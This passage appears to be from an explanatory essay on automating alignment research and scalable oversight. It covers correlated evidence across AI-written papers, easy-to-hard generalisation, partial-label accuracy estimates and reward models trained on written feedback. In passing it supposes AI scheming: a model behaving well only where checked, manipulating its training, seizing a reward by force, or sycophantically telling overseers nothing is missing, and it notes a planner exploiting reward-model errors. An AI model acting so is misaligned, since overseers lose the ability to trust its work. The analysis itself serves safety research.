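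One reader thought that Bowkis and colleagues exaggerate the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people will know some AI research is poor without knowing which, so they will trust all of it less. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of papers by humans would, and the main loss would be in productivity.

This is plausible, but the discount has to apply to the papers as a group. Suppose a cautious developer lets each paper reduce the odds of scheming by only a tenth instead of a half. After ten papers, the chance of scheming is 26%, which seems suitably careful. After a hundred, it is 0.003%, although the shared theory is no better supported than before. AI can produce papers so quickly that discounting each one separately soon stops being enough.

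Some links between papers are easy to see, such as when two use the same technique. Others appear only when three or more papers are considered together. If someone tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Checking the papers in pairs would miss a link like that.

Correlations can also change. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. When prices fell, far more loans defaulted together than the models had predicted. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar risk in alignment. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't will fail together.

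One suggestion is to borrow a method from safety engineering, where people draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which others. Prover-estimator debate also partly accounts for such dependence, since its estimator considers subclaims in combination, but it is practical only when there are few subclaims.

Another suggestion is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first agent's score would depend on how accurate the predictions were. People would have less to read and fewer links between studies to consider. But if the original papers shared a false assumption, the first agent could repeat it in the new studies and still get a perfect score.

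### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, partly because his goal is more modest. He wants AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. People would then not have to judge work far beyond their own ability, and the AI they had to trust would be less capable than a superintelligence.

Carlsmith separates kinds of research by how people can check them. In the easiest kind to check, the goal is to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, people can test ideas with experiments or check them with formal methods like those of mathematics. In conceptual research they can do neither, so they have to rely on thought and argument. His examples of conceptual research include philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where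 people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

This division doesn't depend on how much thought went into an idea. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. His examples of conceptual research include the original proposals for iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, and the writing of overall safety strategies.

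He thinks much of alignment research is normal science, and that developers should automate this part first. The resulting AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, how training generalises and ways to read a model's internal activity. People could then use the best methods to supervise conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching the level of top human experts won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

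However, he accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The ten papers misled the developers at this step. Better experiments can make each paper more reliable, but they help developers combine the evidence only if some of the experiments test what the papers have in common.

Another critic argued that normal science also depends on judgements that experiments don't supply. The critic had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about one millisecond and about ten. The shorter figure was probably a measurement of how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells, which the researchers had assumed was the same thing. Repeating the experiments would not have revealed this, because both results were reproducible.

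This is still normal science by Carlsmith's definition, because people can test the explanation once somebody has thought of it. It is harder to know whether an AI has thought of everything important. A person can usually check an AI's claim that a study rests on a false assumption, but if the AI reports that nothing is missing, the person has no specific claim to check. An AI that has learned to please its overseers may also give that answer too readily.

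Carlsmith is also reassured that other fields face similar problems. Companies want AI to develop medicines and business strategies, whose results are slow to arrive and hard to judge, so they have good reason to improve how they evaluate such work. He acknowledges that they may do so too late to help with alignment.

One reply was that companies can often manage without better evaluation. If a new head of marketing is bad at the job, the company eventually notices that it has no new customers. An investor could give an AI $100,000 and promise it a reward for turning it into $1 billion, then wait a year before giving the reward in case fraud comes to light. The AI wouldn't need to have practised on billion-dollar businesses, since people reached the moon without training on moon landings.

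If this is right, general ability may carry over to long tasks, and developers may need fewer labels on such tasks than one would expect. But that would weaken Carlsmith's argument, because companies could then automate most work without solving the problem that matters for alignment. The comparison with the moon landing is also incomplete, because Apollo's engineers flew several test missions before the first landing and could correct what went wrong. The investor's year of waiting helps only if the AI can't take the reward by force.

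### Training on easier problems

If people can't label the real task, developers could train a model on easier tasks and rely on its ability carrying over to the harder one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this with competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions at every level. Their larger model solved 52.5% of a test set covering all five levels when a reward model helped to choose among 1,024 attempts. Taking the most common answer from 256 attempts gave 43 to 46%, depending on the training data.

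In reinforcement learning, supervision on only easy problems could produce better results than rewarding correct final answers on problems of every difficulty. Current models are far better at mathematics, but the finding that a judge can be useful on problems harder than those it was trained on is still relevant.

Sun and colleagues could confirm this because they had the answers to the hard problems. For tasks without answers, Carlsmith suggests training on level 1, testing on level 2, and using the result to estimate how well the ability would carry over to level 3. The estimate assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 is like the step from level 1 to level 2. It would also be worthless if the AI were scheming and behaved well only on the levels that people could check.

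In alignment, the hard task may differ from the easy one in ways other than difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal dishonesty. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may become very good at predicting something else. They propose studying the problem using research projects that finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, much as developers train forecasting models on events whose outcomes are already known.

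### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out a heart problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial labels. Their method divides the supervision among experts without splitting the task itself, so it could work on tasks that nobody knows how to split.

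Each question has $K$ possible answers and each answer has its own specialist. For every question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether their answer is the right one. Most of the time it isn't, so the label merely rules out one option. If $q$ is the share of these questions on which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, its estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

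With four options, a model that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 70\%$. The estimate is below 90% because a wrong answer matches the excluded option only a third of the time.

Partial labels contain less information, so the developer needs more of them. To be as precise as $n$ ordinary labels, the estimate requires

$$\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n$$

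partial ones, where $A$ is the model's true accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many in the example. On a test that asked models to assign financial reports to 16 industries, where accuracy was only about 20%, it would be about 70 times as many.

Yin and colleagues used the partial labels to estimate GPT-5-nano's accuracy on questions from American medical licensing exams at 90.6%, compared with 92.7% using the full set of correct answers. They also used partial labels to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems did better than ones designed by hand. No specialists took part; the researchers generated the partial labels from known answers, so they contained none of the mistakes that real experts would make.

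A safety assessment doesn't fit this format well. A security expert might rule out one way for a model to escape, and an expert on deception might rule out a certain kind of lie. But the formula assumes that the right answer is on the list, and the most worrying danger may be one nobody has listed. The formula also estimates accuracy over many questions, while the developer has to decide about one model.

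### A few expensive labels

A developer could also leave the task whole and follow Shlegeris's suggestion of buying fewer but more careful labels. In one informal estimate, the developer has a budget of $2 million. If a model already trained on many short tasks needs only 1,000 labels on long ones, the developer can spend $2,000 on each, which might buy ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. At the same rate, the 30-hour label for a coffee business would cost $6,000.

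In a more generous version, 100 skilled employees spend five days on each label and finish 1,000 labels in 50 days. The developer could combine these with hundreds of thousands of quick labels by training one part of the reward model on the quick labels and another part to predict how the careful labels would differ. The figure of 1,000 is a guess by someone who thought researchers had done surprisingly few experiments on the question.

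Spending more time on each label doesn't help if every expert believes the same mistaken theory.

### Training a model to write research plans

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few expert judgements are enough on a small piece of alignment research. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a research proposal and wrote a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment. The proposals came from two training programmes for safety researchers, with about 300 for training and 60 for testing. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed report on each plan and scoring it.

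Ye and Benton first trained Haiku directly on Opus's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the average score by 18 points. They treated that as the best achievable result and measured cheaper methods by the share of the improvement they recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score reached} - \text{score before training}}{\text{best score} - \text{score before training}}$$

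The cheaper methods used a second copy of Haiku as the reward model. The most successful one worked in rounds:

1. Opus judges plans from the untrained planner, and the reward model learns to reproduce its full written judgements.
2. The planner trains for 250 steps to write plans that the reward model scores highly.
3. Opus judges a fresh batch of the planner's work, the reward model learns from these judgements, and the planner continues training.

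The third step is needed because the planner gradually learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

| Source of the reward | Share of the improvement recovered | Judgements by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 100%, by definition | on the order of 100,000 |
| Haiku, with the same grading instructions as Opus | 39% | only for checking when to stop |
| Haiku, with grading guidelines written by Opus | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
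| Haiku, trained on Opus's written judgements | 100% | about 10 times fewer |

The written guidelines did not improve on Haiku's own grading, but training on Opus's judgements recovered everything. The reasons for a judgement seem to matter more than the score. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a reward model trained only on scores became unreliable within 200 steps of each update. One trained only on written feedback did as well as one trained on both.

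A tenfold saving still leaves a lot of work for people. The lighter version of the successful method began with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 in each round. If a human expert needed half an hour per plan, the first 3,000 would take 1,500 hours and cost $300,000 at the $200 an hour implied by the earlier estimate. A large developer could afford that, but these were short plans, and a complete research project would take far longer to judge.

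The experiment covered only two kinds of task, with one or two training runs per method. Opus may also be more consistent than human experts, who often disagree about alignment research. Recovering 100% means only that Opus rated the plans as highly as if it had judged every plan during training. Opus only read the plans, so its scores don't show whether the experiments would have worked or answered the right question.
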